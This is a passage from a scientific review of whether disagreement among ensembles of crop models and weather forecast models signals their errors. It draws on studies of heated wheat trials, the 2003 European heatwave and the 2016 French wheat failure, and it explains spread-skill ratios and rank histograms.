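When modellers correct their models and the spread in hot seasons narrows, they have reason to trust the ensemble more only if its error has also fallen. Maiorano and colleagues tested whether spread and error fell together, using 15 of the models from the Arizona study.

The groups received all the Arizona measurements and could change their models as they saw fit. Several had assumed that development keeps speeding up as temperature rises, and changed their models so that it slows in extreme heat. Others made leaves age faster above a threshold temperature, all using a similar formula from earlier work. One group corrected a mistake in how its program added up warmth over the season. Another removed the effect of heat on grain formation because including it did not substantially improve the model.

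Maiorano and colleagues then ran the old and new versions on trials at seven hot sites in Mexico, Egypt, India, Sudan, Bangladesh and Brazil. The groups knew when the wheat at these sites had flowered and ripened, but they had not seen the yields, except for one harvest in Mexico.

In Arizona, where the groups had tuned their models, variance and error fell together. The variance among the models dropped by 27 per cent and the squared error of the ensemble mean by 33 per cent. At the other sites the variance dropped by 49 per cent, but the squared error of the mean rose by 27 per cent. (Maiorano and colleagues call this quantity squared bias. They calculate it separately for each treatment before averaging, so it equals the squared error of the ensemble mean in the identity derived earlier.) With the models' original average squared error set to 100, these percentages imply the following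 values for the new sites:

| | Old versions | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average squared error | 100 | 63 |
| Variance among members | 84 | 43 |
| Squared error of the ensemble mean | 16 | 20 |

The typical model became much more accurate, but only because it moved closer to the other models. The standard deviation among the models fell by 29 per cent, while the typical error of their mean rose by 13 per cent. With only seven sites, the rise may be due to chance, and Maiorano and colleagues treat the old and new values as similar. Similarly, the ensemble median's relative error in yield fell by only 2 per cent at the sites outside Arizona, though it fell by 38 per cent in Arizona.

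A user who judged the ensemble by its spread would have seen a large improvement. Maiorano and colleagues required the median to vary by no more than 13.5 per cent between random selections of models. Eight new models could meet this criterion, while fifteen old ones could not. But the criterion measures how much the median depends on which models are included, and an ensemble can meet it with a wrong answer.

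The same problem affected an estimate of prediction error that added the squared error in Arizona to the variance at the new sites. The improvements had reduced both components, so the estimate fell by 47 per cent, but the actual squared error of the ensemble mean at the new sites had not fallen. Maiorano and colleagues recommend that future estimates use the squared error at the new sites instead of the error in Arizona.

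Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they put new temperature functions, derived from published measurements and the Arizona data, into four wheat models. Across seven sites with different temperatures, the error in yield fell by 19 to 50 per cent, and by 42 per cent on average. The new functions evidently made the models more accurate at sites whose yields had not been used for tuning. But the table above shows that individual models can improve this much while their mean does not, so we cannot assume that an ensemble would improve too.

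These comparisons average over many treatments, so they don't show whether the hot seasons with the widest spread also had the largest errors. Testing that would require correlating spread with error across many environments, preferably among seasons of similar temperature. If both merely rise with temperature, measuring the temperature gives the same warning as running 30 crop models. Disagreement is worth the extra effort only if it also separates good predictions from bad ones at a given temperature, or reveals an unfamiliar condition that nobody thought to measure.

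### Disagreement in global yield projections

Most global crop models cannot be calibrated field by field, but they can still get the effect of heat right on average. *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures* (2017) compared nine global models with American harvest records. The models closely reproduced how yields of unirrigated crops had responded to time spent at temperatures between 0 and 42°C. In the harvest records, one extra day at 33 to 36°C cut maize yields by about 4 per cent. Only 7 of 42 such temperature effects differed significantly between simulations and observations, although the estimates were less certain at the hottest temperatures.

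In *Exploring uncertainties in global crop yield projections in a large ensemble*, Müller, Franke and colleagues (2021) projected future yields by combining nine crop models with up to 45 climate models from CMIP's fifth phase and 34 from its sixth. Running every pair would have taken too much computing time, so they replaced each crop model with an emulator, a set of fitted equations that approximates its output. To find the crop models' share of the variance in the projections, they averaged each crop model's results over all the climate models and calculated how much these averages differed. They found the climate models' share in the same way, by averaging each climate model's results over all the crop models.

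Crop models and climate models contributed about equally to the spread over the century as a whole. Crop models contributed more in the first half, when the climate projections were still similar, and the climate models' share grew later. Crop models caused most of the spread for maize and wheat, as in the wheat pilot, while climate models mattered more for soybean and rice.

Carbon dioxide was a major source of disagreement among the global crop models. When Müller and colleagues switched off its fertilising effect, the models agreed more closely. They note that few experiments exist to guide modellers at the very high concentrations projected for the end of the century under high emissions. The wheat pilot had found fairly close agreement on the effect of carbon dioxide, but it covered only one crop, at four sites with good data, and used models that several groups had already checked against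 field experiments.

The total spread grew with warming, fastest around the middle of the century, and levelled off towards the century's end. Müller and colleagues capped the temperature increase at 6°C because the emulators were unreliable beyond that. Under high emissions, the newer climate models exceeded that cap on an average of 22 per cent of cropland. The cap may have held down the spread, so the levelling off does not mean that the models start to agree again in extreme heat.

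*Substantial Differences in Crop Yield Sensitivities Between Models* (Müller, Jägermeyr and colleagues, 2024) varied the conditions one by one instead of following a climate projection. The design combined four levels of carbon dioxide, seven of temperature, nine of water and three of nitrogen, giving 756 simulations of 31 years each for a model that ran them all. The nine models perform similarly against historical yields, but their sensitivities to the four inputs differ substantially, often more between models than between regions. Müller and colleagues suggest that processes can offset one another in the historical period and stop doing so in future conditions. They want modellers to test each response against dedicated experiments as well as past yields.

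A single model can be responsible for much of the disagreement. In the 2021 ensemble, pDSSAT projected a median fall of 41 per cent in global maize production by the end of the century under high emissions, using the newer climate models. The next largest median fall from any crop model was 21 per cent. Removing pDSSAT would cut the total variance for maize by more than half, making the projections look much more certain without any new evidence that the other eight models are right. The outlier could be right, since only a minority of models reproduced the damage in the hottest Arizona seasons.

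## Crop experiments in which models agreed and were wrong

In the heated wheat trials in Arizona, the models disagreed and their median was wrong, so a user watching the spread would have had a correct warning. In other trials and harvests, most or all of the models erred in the same direction. Few of the studies that found this measured how the spread changed, but several report enough detail to judge whether it could have served as a warning.

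### Wheat sown early in New Zealand

Canterbury, on New Zealand's South Island, has some of the highest wheat yields in the world. Farmers there usually sow winter wheat in April or May. Researchers tested whether sowing in February or March would raise yields further by giving the crop more time to catch sunlight. For six seasons they grew one variety with ample water and fertiliser on two farms, one of which has twice set the world record for wheat yield. They sowed it on up to four dates and, on one of the farms, at four densities between 50 and 200 seeds per square metre.

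In *Simulation of winter wheat response to variable sowing dates and densities*, Dueri and colleagues tested 29 wheat models on 50 combinations of season, sowing date and density. At the usual date and density, the ensemble median was typically about 10 per cent off the measured yield. It also reproduced how yield rose with density and then levelled off in crops sown at the usual time. The simulated response was the same for crops sown early, but their measured yield fell as density rose from 50 to 150 seeds per square metre.

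The fall is uncertain, because density had no significant effect on the measured yields in an analysis of variance, either alone or in combination with sowing date. Its effect on the simulated yields was highly significant, although that test treated the results of 29 models as independent observations. The firmer conclusion is that the models simulated a benefit from dense sowing that the trial as a whole did not confirm.

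Dueri and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the death of tillers, the side shoots that grow from the base of a wheat plant and can each carry an ear of grain. A crop sown in late summer grows fast while the soil is warm and produces many tillers, which then shade one another, and some die over the winter. Denser sowing starts this competition sooner, so sowing more seeds may not produce more ears.

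Sensors in the field tracked the process by measuring the share of sunlight that the leaves caught. In crops sown in February, this share rose quickly, declined during the winter and recovered in spring. Only 13 of the 29 models reported this share. Of those 13, three simulated a winter decline for the crop sown in February 2015 and two for the crop sown in February 2014. None simulated the decline that the sensors also recorded in the crop sown in March 2014.

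The three models that simulated a decline did not predict yield better than the others. One represents tillers in detail, but another treats the whole crop as a single leaf and a single grain, so a model can get the winter decline right without simulating its cause. Early sowing also encourages disease, which the models do not include and which may have lowered the yields of the early crops. Tiller death is a well-supported explanation for the missed response, but probably not a complete one.

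The models also got some yields right for the wrong reason. At 50 seeds per square metre, earlier sowing raised both the measured and the simulated yield, but the measured increase came from heavier grains and the simulated increase came from more grains.

The trial is good evidence that most of the models were missing the same process. Dueri and colleagues plot the range of the middle half of the models but do not report whether it was wider for early sowing, so it is unclear whether the models' spread would have revealed the problem.

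### How calibration hid the missing process

The groups calibrated their models on a season that included crops sown in February and March, so they had data on the conditions in which the models failed. Calibration can adjust a model's parameters but cannot add a missing process. Dueri and colleagues suspect that calibration compensated for the missing tiller death by lowering simulated yields elsewhere. In the calibration season, the ensemble overestimated the yields of early-sown crops and underestimated those of crops sown at the usual time.

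An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a crop sown at the usual time yields 12 tonnes per hectare and an early, dense crop yields 10. A model without tiller death simulates 12 tonnes for both. If the modellers fit it to both crops at once, the best compromise is 11 tonnes for each. The average error is now zero, and the largest error has halved from 2 tonnes to 1. But the model is now wrong about the ordinary crop, which it had simulated correctly, and it still simulates the same yield for both. If 29 groups fit their models to the same crops, many will settle on similar compromises, which brings the models' results closer together without adding the missing process.

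### The European heatwave of 2003

In the summer of 2003, temperatures in parts of Europe were more than 5°C above average. Maize production in the European Union fell short by 21 per cent and wheat production by 11 per cent. *State-of-the-art global models underestimate impacts from climate extremes* (Schewe et al., 2019) tested whether 12 global crop models could reproduce these losses when given the observed weather. For each country, it measured how far observed and simulated yields fell below their own long-term trends, in standard deviations, so a model that always simulates yields too high could still do well.

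Maize yields fell by more than one standard deviation in five countries, and in three of these all 12 models underestimated the loss. Nine countries had wheat losses of that size. All the models underestimated the loss in two of them, and more than three-quarters did so in seven. In France and Italy, no model simulated a large enough loss for either crop.

The models still disagreed about wheat in France, Italy, Portugal and Greece, where nearly half of them simulated a better harvest than normal. This gave users good reason to distrust the median, but the full range would also have misled them in France and Italy, where the actual harvests fell outside it. Schewe and colleagues do not compare this spread with the spread in ordinary years, so it is unknown whether the heatwave widened it.

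Some of the shared error came from how the groups ran the models. All the simulations assumed that irrigated land always had enough water, which raised the simulated yields in countries with a lot of irrigation, such as France and Italy. Timing may also have contributed, because winter wheat in some simulations probably ripened early enough to escape the heat.

The same study also includes a case where spread did follow error. Global hydrological models simulated river flow at 12 European measuring stations in August 2003. Where the flow had dropped furthest below normal, as on the Rhine and parts of the Danube, most models came close to the measured value and to one another. On the Elbe and the Oder, where the drop was moderate, many models exaggerated it, and their results tended to differ more. The spread was therefore a guide to the size of the errors, but not to how extreme the drought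 was.

### Thirteen models over four decades

Because a single summer could be a special case, Heinicke, Frieler and colleagues (2022) looked at national yields from 1971 to 2012 in *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield responses to droughts and heatwaves*. They took the dates of droughts and heatwaves from a disaster database, averaged the yield changes over all events of each type, and did the same with yields simulated by 13 global crop models. They counted a model as showing an effect if its average yield in the event years was clearly below normal.

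| Crop and event | Average measured loss | Models that detected a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, drought | 4.3% | 12 of 13 |
| Maize, heatwave | 8.2% | 11 of 13 |
| Wheat, drought | 6.7% | all |
| Wheat, heatwave | 4.5% | 6 |
| Soybean, drought | 3.4% | 10 of 12 |
| Soybean, heatwave | 2.2% | 9 of 12 |
| Rice, drought | 1.3% | 5 of 10 |

Most models showed most of the losses but underestimated them. On average, simulated yields were about 3 per cent too high for maize in heatwaves and for wheat in droughts, so the typical model missed between a third and a half of the loss. These results come from the best run of each model, and a user who had to choose a run in advance could have done worse. The exception was soybean in droughts, for which most models came close to the measured loss and four overestimated it.

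In ordinary years, the models overestimated some yields and underestimated others. In years with a drought or heatwave, when accuracy mattered most, they rarely overstated the loss, so few errors cancelled and averaging helped least.

Heinicke and colleagues checked whether the simulated crops had been growing at the wrong time of year and missed the bad weather. This partly explained the errors for heatwaves, because runs with more hot days in the growing season came closer to the real losses. They found no such relationship for droughts. They suggest that many models let plants resume growth too readily once the weather improves, and that stressed plants suffer more from pests and diseases, which the models leave out. Heinicke and colleagues do not report the spread between models for individual events.

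### A heat response restored in one model

If models share an error because a process is missing or wrongly modelled, adding or correcting that process should reduce the error. *Winter wheat yield responses to extreme heat in the North China Plain* (You, Bett-Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a region that grows about 71 per cent of China's wheat. It compares harvest records with simulations from seven global models and counts the days above 34°C in each season.

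In 16 prefectures, recorded yields fell significantly as the number of hot days rose, by an average of 87 kilograms per hectare for each extra day. Some of the seven models simulated such a decline in a few places, but none did so consistently across the centre of the plain. In the provinces of Shandong and Henan, where heat damage was widespread, the models' average was close to the typical yield, but its correlation with the year-to-year variation in actual harvests was only 0.00 in Shandong and 0.09 in Henan. Checking only the average yield would have missed this error.

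The comparison is somewhat biased against the models. You et al. chose simulations that assumed full irrigation, but in the real fields hot seasons also tended to be dry. Some of the damage they associate with heat may have come from drought, which the simulations excluded.

They then changed an eighth model, JULES-crop, which is part of a British model of the land surface. In its original version, wheat develops more slowly above 22°C and stops developing at 32°C, so a heatwave postpones ripening. In the revised version, You and colleagues let development continue at its fastest rate above 22°C and made heat speed up the ageing of the leaves. The simulated wheat then ripened earlier and had less time to fill its grain. The original version reproduced the decline in yield at none of the 16 sites, and the revised version reproduced it at seven.

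This supports the idea that the missing response came from how the model treated heat, although You and colleagues made both changes together and cannot say how much each contributed. The correlation between simulated and recorded yields rose only from 0.25 to 0.30 on average, and it fell in 16 of 54 prefectures. Some groups in the Arizona study had done the opposite and made development slow down in extreme heat, so modellers have not settled on one rule. You and colleagues do not report whether the seven global models disagreed more in hot years.

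Rice models have a similar weakness. TABLE, a platform for research on food systems, summarises a synthesis of 214 experiments in which researchers warmed rice fields. One extra day above 30°C while the plants were forming their grain-bearing parts reduced yield by 1.1 to 1.8 per cent, and global crop models underestimated this effect.

### Too much rain

Modellers have paid less attention to excess water than to heat and drought. Waterlogged soil holds too little oxygen for roots to work properly. According to AgMIP, waterlogging affects 27 per cent of the world's cultivated land each year, but assessments of climate change and agriculture usually leave it out. *Negative impacts of climate change on crop yields are underestimated* (Nóia Júnior, Asseng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the processes that crop models contain and finds that most models cannot simulate several kinds of damage, including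 damage from heavy rain and waterlogging.

*Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes* (Auer, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 global models with regional yields of maize, rice, soybean and winter wheat from 1981 to 2016. In extremely wet conditions, the best model underestimated the loss in 83 per cent of cases and the worst in 95 per cent. In combined heat and drought, the range was 38 to 77 per cent. The models simulated some loss in about 70 per cent of hot or dry events, but in fewer than half of wet ones.

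The supplement by Auer and colleagues allows a rough check on disagreement. In wet conditions, most models' yield changes centred on zero. In combined heat and drought, the models' typical results differed much more, especially for soybean, where losses ranged from small to very large. The models therefore gave similar answers in wet conditions, where nearly all of them were too optimistic, and differed most in combined heat and drought, where they understated losses least often. This is the opposite of what a user of a disagreement alarm would want. However, these are differences between typical results over many events, and the spread for a single event could behave differently.

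Including a process in a model does not guarantee that the model will simulate its effects correctly. Five of the 13 models simulate stress from waterlogging, yet all 13 usually understated the losses. The model pDSSAT, which is not one of the five, captured the damage that wet conditions did to rice, wheat and soybean better than most. One of the five, ACEA, simulated higher maize yields in wet conditions. Simulating the cycling of carbon and nitrogen in the soil seemed to help. In a statistical analysis of soybean in wet conditions, it lowered the estimated chance of understating a loss from 91 to 81 per cent.

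The ensemble median was consistently among the weaker performers. For maize in wet conditions, it understated the loss in 96 per cent of cases, more often than any individual model. A short calculation shows how a median can be worse than all its members. The median of 13 models is too optimistic whenever at least seven of them are. Suppose that each model understates 80 per cent of losses and that they do so independently of one another. The chance that at least seven of them understate a given loss is

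$$\sum_{k=7}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{13-k} \approx 0.99$$

The median would understate 99 per cent of losses, even though the models in this example fail on the same cases no more often than chance would produce. This happens simply because each model tends to understate losses. The same arithmetic favours the median when each model is more likely to be right than wrong about which side of a threshold the truth lies on.

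### The French wheat harvest of 2016

In 2016, French farmers had their worst wheat harvest in decades, and forecasters did not predict it. *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss* (Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues, 2018) covers the 27 departments that grow about two-thirds of the country's wheat. Yields there were 27.7 per cent below the long-term trend, and every department lost at least 17 per cent. The national yield was 5.4 tonnes per hectare, the lowest since 1986, according to *Climate Extremes and Their Implications for Impact and Risk Assessment* (Ben-Ari, 2020). Forecasts just before the harvest were for 7.23 tonnes, close to the average of the previous five years.

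None of the public forecasting systems predicted the size of the loss. Some regional experts had worried about flooded fields and leaf diseases, but the crop had looked strong at the end of winter, and forecasters trusted fungicides to control the diseases. Most experts expected a roughly normal harvest until it began in mid-July.

In *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France*, Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues (2023) used many field trials at eight research stations to work out how much of the loss each cause accounted for. Thick cloud and heavy rain around flowering reduced the number of grains, and wet soil and disease later kept the grains small.

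| Cause | Share of the yield loss |
|---|---|
| Too little sunlight | 31% |
| Lack of oxygen in wet soil | 26% |
| Rain damage to flowers | 19% |
| Fungal diseases of the leaves | 11% |
| Ear blight, a fungal disease | 10% |

They also calibrated a wheat model, DSSAT-Nwheat, on trials from 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2019. Its typical yield error in those years was 6 per cent, but it overestimated the 2016 harvest. It responds to a lack of sunlight, but it does not simulate the other four causes, which together account for 66 per cent of the loss. Clouds, rain and wet soil occurred together in 2016, so the exact shares are less certain than they look. Even so, the missing causes explain how a model with a small error in four fairly normal years could fail badly in 2016.

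No one has published an ensemble spread for this harvest, so it is unclear whether a group of models would have disagreed beforehand. Ben-Ari and colleagues note that forecasters did not routinely use ensembles of crop models. They recommend using ensembles, but say the models in them would also need to include the missing mechanisms.

An exceptionally warm November and December preceded the wettest May since at least 1959, and no earlier season in the records had combined such a warm autumn with such a wet spring. Ben-Ari and colleagues fitted a statistical model to earlier harvests and estimated that the odds of an extreme loss in 2016 were 35 times their usual level. They had chosen the model's variables after seeing what happened in 2016, so this does not prove that anyone could have forecast the loss. But a comparison with past weather was enough to show that the season was unfamiliar,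 whether or not crop models disagreed.

### When a missing process shows up as disagreement

A process missing from every model, like the wheat rust described earlier, increases the models' error without increasing the spread of their predictions.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the models simulates the loss $D$ correctly, the rest simulate no loss at all, and the models are otherwise identical. The ensemble mean is then too high by $(1-p)D$. The standard deviation among the models, with $n$ in the denominator, is

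$$D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The median is too high by the full $D$ as long as fewer than half of the models include the process. For 13 models and a loss of 2 tonnes per hectare, this gives:

| Models that include the process | Error of the mean (tonnes) | Error of the median (tonnes) | Standard deviation (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
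| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement first gives a warning when one group adds the process to its model, but a user who removes that model as an outlier also removes the warning. The median does not improve until a majority of the groups have added the process. The spread then stays wide even though the median is right, so the disagreement is now a false alarm.

Real models can also include a loss but underestimate it. With five of 13 models simulating waterlogging, we would expect from the table that they would disagree widely in wet conditions, but most of the models in the study by Auer and colleagues still gave yield changes centred on zero. Either the added code has too little effect, or the simulated soils do not become wet enough to trigger it. Models can therefore agree and miss a loss when they simulate its cause too weakly, as well as when they omit it.

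### Getting the direction right but not the size

These models are more useful for predicting whether a loss will occur than for predicting its size. Twelve of the 13 models tested by Heinicke and colleagues correctly simulated lower maize yields in droughts. Auer and colleagues found that, in most regions, the models simulated some loss in nearly every event that combined heat and drought. An aid agency that only needs to know which regions to watch could use these predictions even if the simulated losses are a third too small.

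The models that Heinicke and colleagues tested understated losses by different amounts for different crops, and some overstated the effect of drought on soybean. If the models always simulated half of the real loss, a user could correct the figure by doubling it. With these models, a correction that worked for wheat would make those soybean forecasts worse.

In these cases, the useful warning comes from the predicted yield, and disagreement adds little. When 12 of 13 models predict a loss, their agreement is good evidence that yields will fall, but not of how much. Excess rain is harder to deal with because the models usually simulate no loss from it. The French forecast for 2016 was close to the recent average, so there was no predicted loss to scale up.

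## Weather and seasonal forecasts, where spread is checked against outcomes

Crop forecasters find out only once a year how accurate a prediction was, and harvests like the French one of 2016 are rare. Weather forecasters run a new ensemble every day and can compare the whole forecast with measurements within about two weeks. After a few years they have thousands of pairs of spread and error from nearly the same system, so weather forecasts are the best test of whether disagreement predicts error.

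A weather ensemble is usually one model run many times. Forecasters vary the starting state, the model or both (Scher and Messori, 2020, *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes 50 such runs, plus one unaltered control.

### Two scores for spread

The spread-skill ratio compares the average spread with the average error. For an ensemble of $n$ members it is

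$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n+1}{n}\,\langle s^2\rangle}{\langle(\bar{x}-y)^2\rangle}}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance among the members, $\bar{x}$ their mean, $y$ the observed value, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many forecasts. A ratio of 1 means that spread and error match on average. Below 1 the ensemble is under-dispersed, and above 1 it has too much spread.

The factor $(n+1)/n$, which also appears under the "indistinguishable" hypothesis, allows for the sampling error in the mean of a small ensemble. Without it, a perfect ensemble of 10 members would look about 5 per cent under-dispersed. Forecasters also need to allow for measurement errors and any constant bias, because both increase the apparent error without affecting the spread.

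To draw a rank histogram, forecasters sort the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and record where the observation falls among them. With nine members there are ten possible positions, and in a reliable ensemble the observation falls in each one 10 per cent of the time. The observation should therefore fall outside the members' range in 20 per cent of forecasts, so a single observation outside the range is not evidence of a fault.

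| Shape of the histogram | Where the observations fall | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equally often in every position | Spread is right on average |
| U-shaped | Too often below or above all members | Too little spread |
| Dome-shaped | Too often in the middle | Too much spread |
| Sloped | Too often towards one end | Bias |

Both scores can miss a serious fault. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, examined Canadian five-day temperature forecasts for one summer. In the south-eastern United States, the members' temperatures varied too much from day to day, and the ensemble forecast extreme warmth too often. Yet with the average bias removed, spread matched error and the rank histogram was nearly flat. An artificial ensemble with the same kind of fault shows how this can happen. Its spread was too wide on ordinary days, and all its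 members tended to be too extreme on unusual days. These errors offset each other in the averages.

### Predicting which forecasts will fail

An ensemble can have a good average ratio even if its spread never changes from day to day. Suppose the typical error is 1°C on calm days and 3°C on stormy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. An ensemble with a spread of 2.2°C every day would have a ratio of 1, but its spread would not show which forecasts to distrust.

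Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued that the obvious test of spread, its correlation with error across individual forecasts, need not give a high value even for a perfect ensemble. Spread describes a range of possible errors, and each forecast produces only one error from that range. If one forecast has a spread of 1°C and another 2°C, both spreads are exactly right, and errors are normally distributed, the forecast with the larger spread will still be more accurate about 30 per cent of the time.

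A short calculation gives the highest correlation that a perfect ensemble can reach. Let the true spread $\sigma$ vary between forecasts so that its logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation $\beta$. The error of the ensemble mean is $\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable, independent of $\sigma$, whose average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The covariance between the spread and the size of the error is therefore $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the variance of $\sigma$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

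$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\left(1-e^{-\beta^2}\right)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}e^{-\beta^2}}}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is zero if the spread never varies, and it cannot exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, however much the spread varies. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, put $\beta$ at 0.3 to 0.5 for real ensembles, which allows a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. In the studies they reviewed, on forecasts ranging from storm tracks to rainfall, measured correlations were generally below 0.6 to 0.7 and often poor.

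Such a modest correlation can still be useful. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a perfectly known spread, flagging the 10 per cent of forecasts with the widest spread would catch about 40 per cent of the largest 10 per cent of errors. The 10 per cent of forecasts with the narrowest spread would contain almost none of these errors. Most of the large errors would still go unflagged, because they would occur on days when the spread was moderate.

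Whitaker and Loughe likewise expected spread to be most informative when it is unusually wide or narrow, and in places where it varies a lot from day to day. The second expectation held in American operational forecasts from two winters, according to NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble to measure how much a user gains overall. Predicting the error from past days with similar spread was only 3 per cent better, on a standard score, than predicting it from all past days. Using the full set of members raised the gain to 6 per cent.

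### The noise in a small ensemble's spread

These limits assume that forecasters know the true spread, but they have to estimate it from a finite number of members. By chance, the members sometimes lie unusually far apart or close together, so the cases with the widest measured spread include many in which the true uncertainty was ordinary.

Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, worked out how much this weakens the spread-error relationship. They fitted a straight line to squared error against ensemble variance. With unlimited members, a reliable ensemble would give a slope of 1. With fewer members the expected slope is

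$$\frac{\text{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\text{Var}(\sigma^2)+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Here $\text{Var}(\sigma^2)$ measures how much the true variance differs between forecasts, and the noise is the sampling error in estimating that variance. In one of their artificial experiments, the true variance typically differed from its average by about a quarter. There the formula gives a slope of 0.89 with 250 members, 0.61 with 51 and 0.24 with 11. With two members the slope would be only 0.03, so the gap between two forecasts would be almost useless for telling which day was riskier. The slope would be steeper if the true variance differed more between forecasts.

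Spaeth and Roberts then tested ECMWF's temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead, using starting dates from 2005 to 2024. The spread-error slopes were well below 1, but over about 85 per cent of the globe they did not differ significantly from those expected of a reliable ensemble of that size. So a weak spread-error relationship can come from having too few ensemble members as well as from a bad model.

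In forecasts made with ten members of the chance of a week with near-average temperatures, most of the apparent differences were noise. Most of the forecast probabilities lay between 10 and 60 per cent, but the corresponding actual frequencies ranged only from 27 to 34 per cent. With 100 members, the forecast probabilities covered a narrower range, 19 to 41 per cent, while the actual frequencies covered a wider one, 23 to 36 per cent.

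### Correcting ensembles that are too confident

Forecasters compared spread with error over many forecasts and found that early ensembles were usually under-dispersed, meaning their spread was too small relative to their error. Clark (2010) lists possible causes for regional forecasts, including poor allowance for errors in the model itself and grids too coarse to represent small-scale weather.

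One remedy is to change how the members differ. Scher and Messori describe how ECMWF does this. Different estimates of the starting state alone produce too little spread, so the centre adds disturbances chosen because they grow quickly. During each run, it also randomly alters the effects of processes that the model only approximates, such as clouds. These alterations vary smoothly over space and time to imitate plausible errors in the model's formulas.

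Leutbecher (2025) shows that spread and error had converged by 2025 in ECMWF's medium-range forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns outside the northern tropics. An upgrade in November 2024 had introduced a new way of representing model uncertainty, along with other changes. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that this upgrade improved the ensemble's upper-air scores more than any other since 2011. But forecasts of near-surface winds had too much spread, and ECMWF's *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* lists this among the problems that the next version addresses. Forecasters could correct both too little spread and too much because they kept scoring each variable.

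The other remedy is recalibration, in which forecasters adjust new forecasts using the errors of past ones. A common method replaces each member $x_i$ with

$$x_i^* = a\,\bar{x} + b\,(x_i-\bar{x})$$

after removing the average bias and expressing temperatures as departures from the seasonal average. The coefficient $a$ rescales the ensemble mean and $b$ rescales the spread. Forecasters estimate both from past forecasts and observations, so the adjustment is sound only as long as the model keeps making similar errors.

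Adjusting the spread alone can make matters worse. In an example from Dirkson and Buehner, the members vary twice as much as the real weather. Suppose that real temperatures typically depart from the seasonal average by 5°C and the members' temperatures by 10°C. With the correlations in their example, the results are:

| | Spread | Error of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 3.2°C | 5.0°C |
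| Random noise added to widen the spread | 5.0°C | 5.0°C |
| Every member's departure from average halved | 1.6°C | 1.6°C |

The original ensemble looks under-dispersed, and adding noise brings the ratio of spread to error to 1. However, someone who forecast the seasonal average every day would have the same typical error, 5.0°C. The correct adjustment reduces the spread and removes most of the error.

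### Combining models in seasonal forecasts

All members of a single-model ensemble share most of that model's faults. Roulston (2005) notes that model error can contribute substantially to forecast error, and that this led forecasters to build multi-model ensembles.

Suppose two seasonal models each have a typical error of 1.0°C but a spread of only 0.5°C, and their errors are correlated at 0.5. Pooling two large ensembles from these models lowers the typical error of the mean to 0.87°C, because some of the errors cancel. It also raises the spread to 0.71°C, because the distance between the two models now counts as spread. The spread-skill ratio therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the models made identical errors, pooling would change neither the error nor the spread.

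Results from DEMETER, a European project that ran seven seasonal models on past decades, fit this explanation. In 2005 Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer attributed the combined ensemble's success mainly to its greater reliability and partly to cancelling errors. In 2008 Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller used artificial forecasts to test when a combination can beat the best single model. They found that it can only when the single models are overconfident, and that even adding a poor model could then help. The DEMETER forecasts showed the same pattern.

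Seasonal forecasters have far less evidence for checking spread than weather forecasters do, because each year adds only one winter. With 20 winters, chance alone shifts the estimated typical error by about 16 per cent in either direction, so a measured ratio of spread to error of 0.8 may not indicate a fault. The spread can also stop being informative before the mean does. In two DEMETER models, the mean was informative about tropical Pacific sea temperatures up to six months ahead, but the spread was informative for only four months in one model and two in the other.

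### Machine-learned ensembles on ordinary days

Machine-learned weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Developers can train some of them to produce the right spread directly by minimising the continuous ranked probability score. For one observation, the version that corrects for ensemble size is

$$A - \frac{D}{2}$$

where $A$ is the members' average distance from the observation and $D$ is the average distance between two different members. Lower scores are better, so the first term penalises distance from the observation and the second rewards distance between members. On average the score is lowest when the members come from the same distribution as the observation, so both too much and too little spread raise it.

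In forecasts of ordinary weather, ensemble spread matches forecast error well. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that, in forecasts for 2020, a nine-member machine-learned ensemble had spread-skill ratios within 4 per cent of 1 for every variable from the third day onwards. Its rank histograms were close to flat. Training on an ensemble score was not enough to produce this result, because the ensemble became under-dispersed when the developers left out either of two other design features.

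Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, also report ratios near 1 for their model in 2020, although it had somewhat too little spread in forecasts about one to eight days ahead. Google DeepMind's GenCast mostly had too much spread in the same comparison.

### Strong and unprecedented storms

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three machine-learned ensembles and ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. For the strongest wind at each place during a forecast, the rank histograms of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 were U-shaped, which indicates too little spread. GenCast had too much spread for global weather, so a global ratio would have given the wrong impression of its reliability in cyclones.

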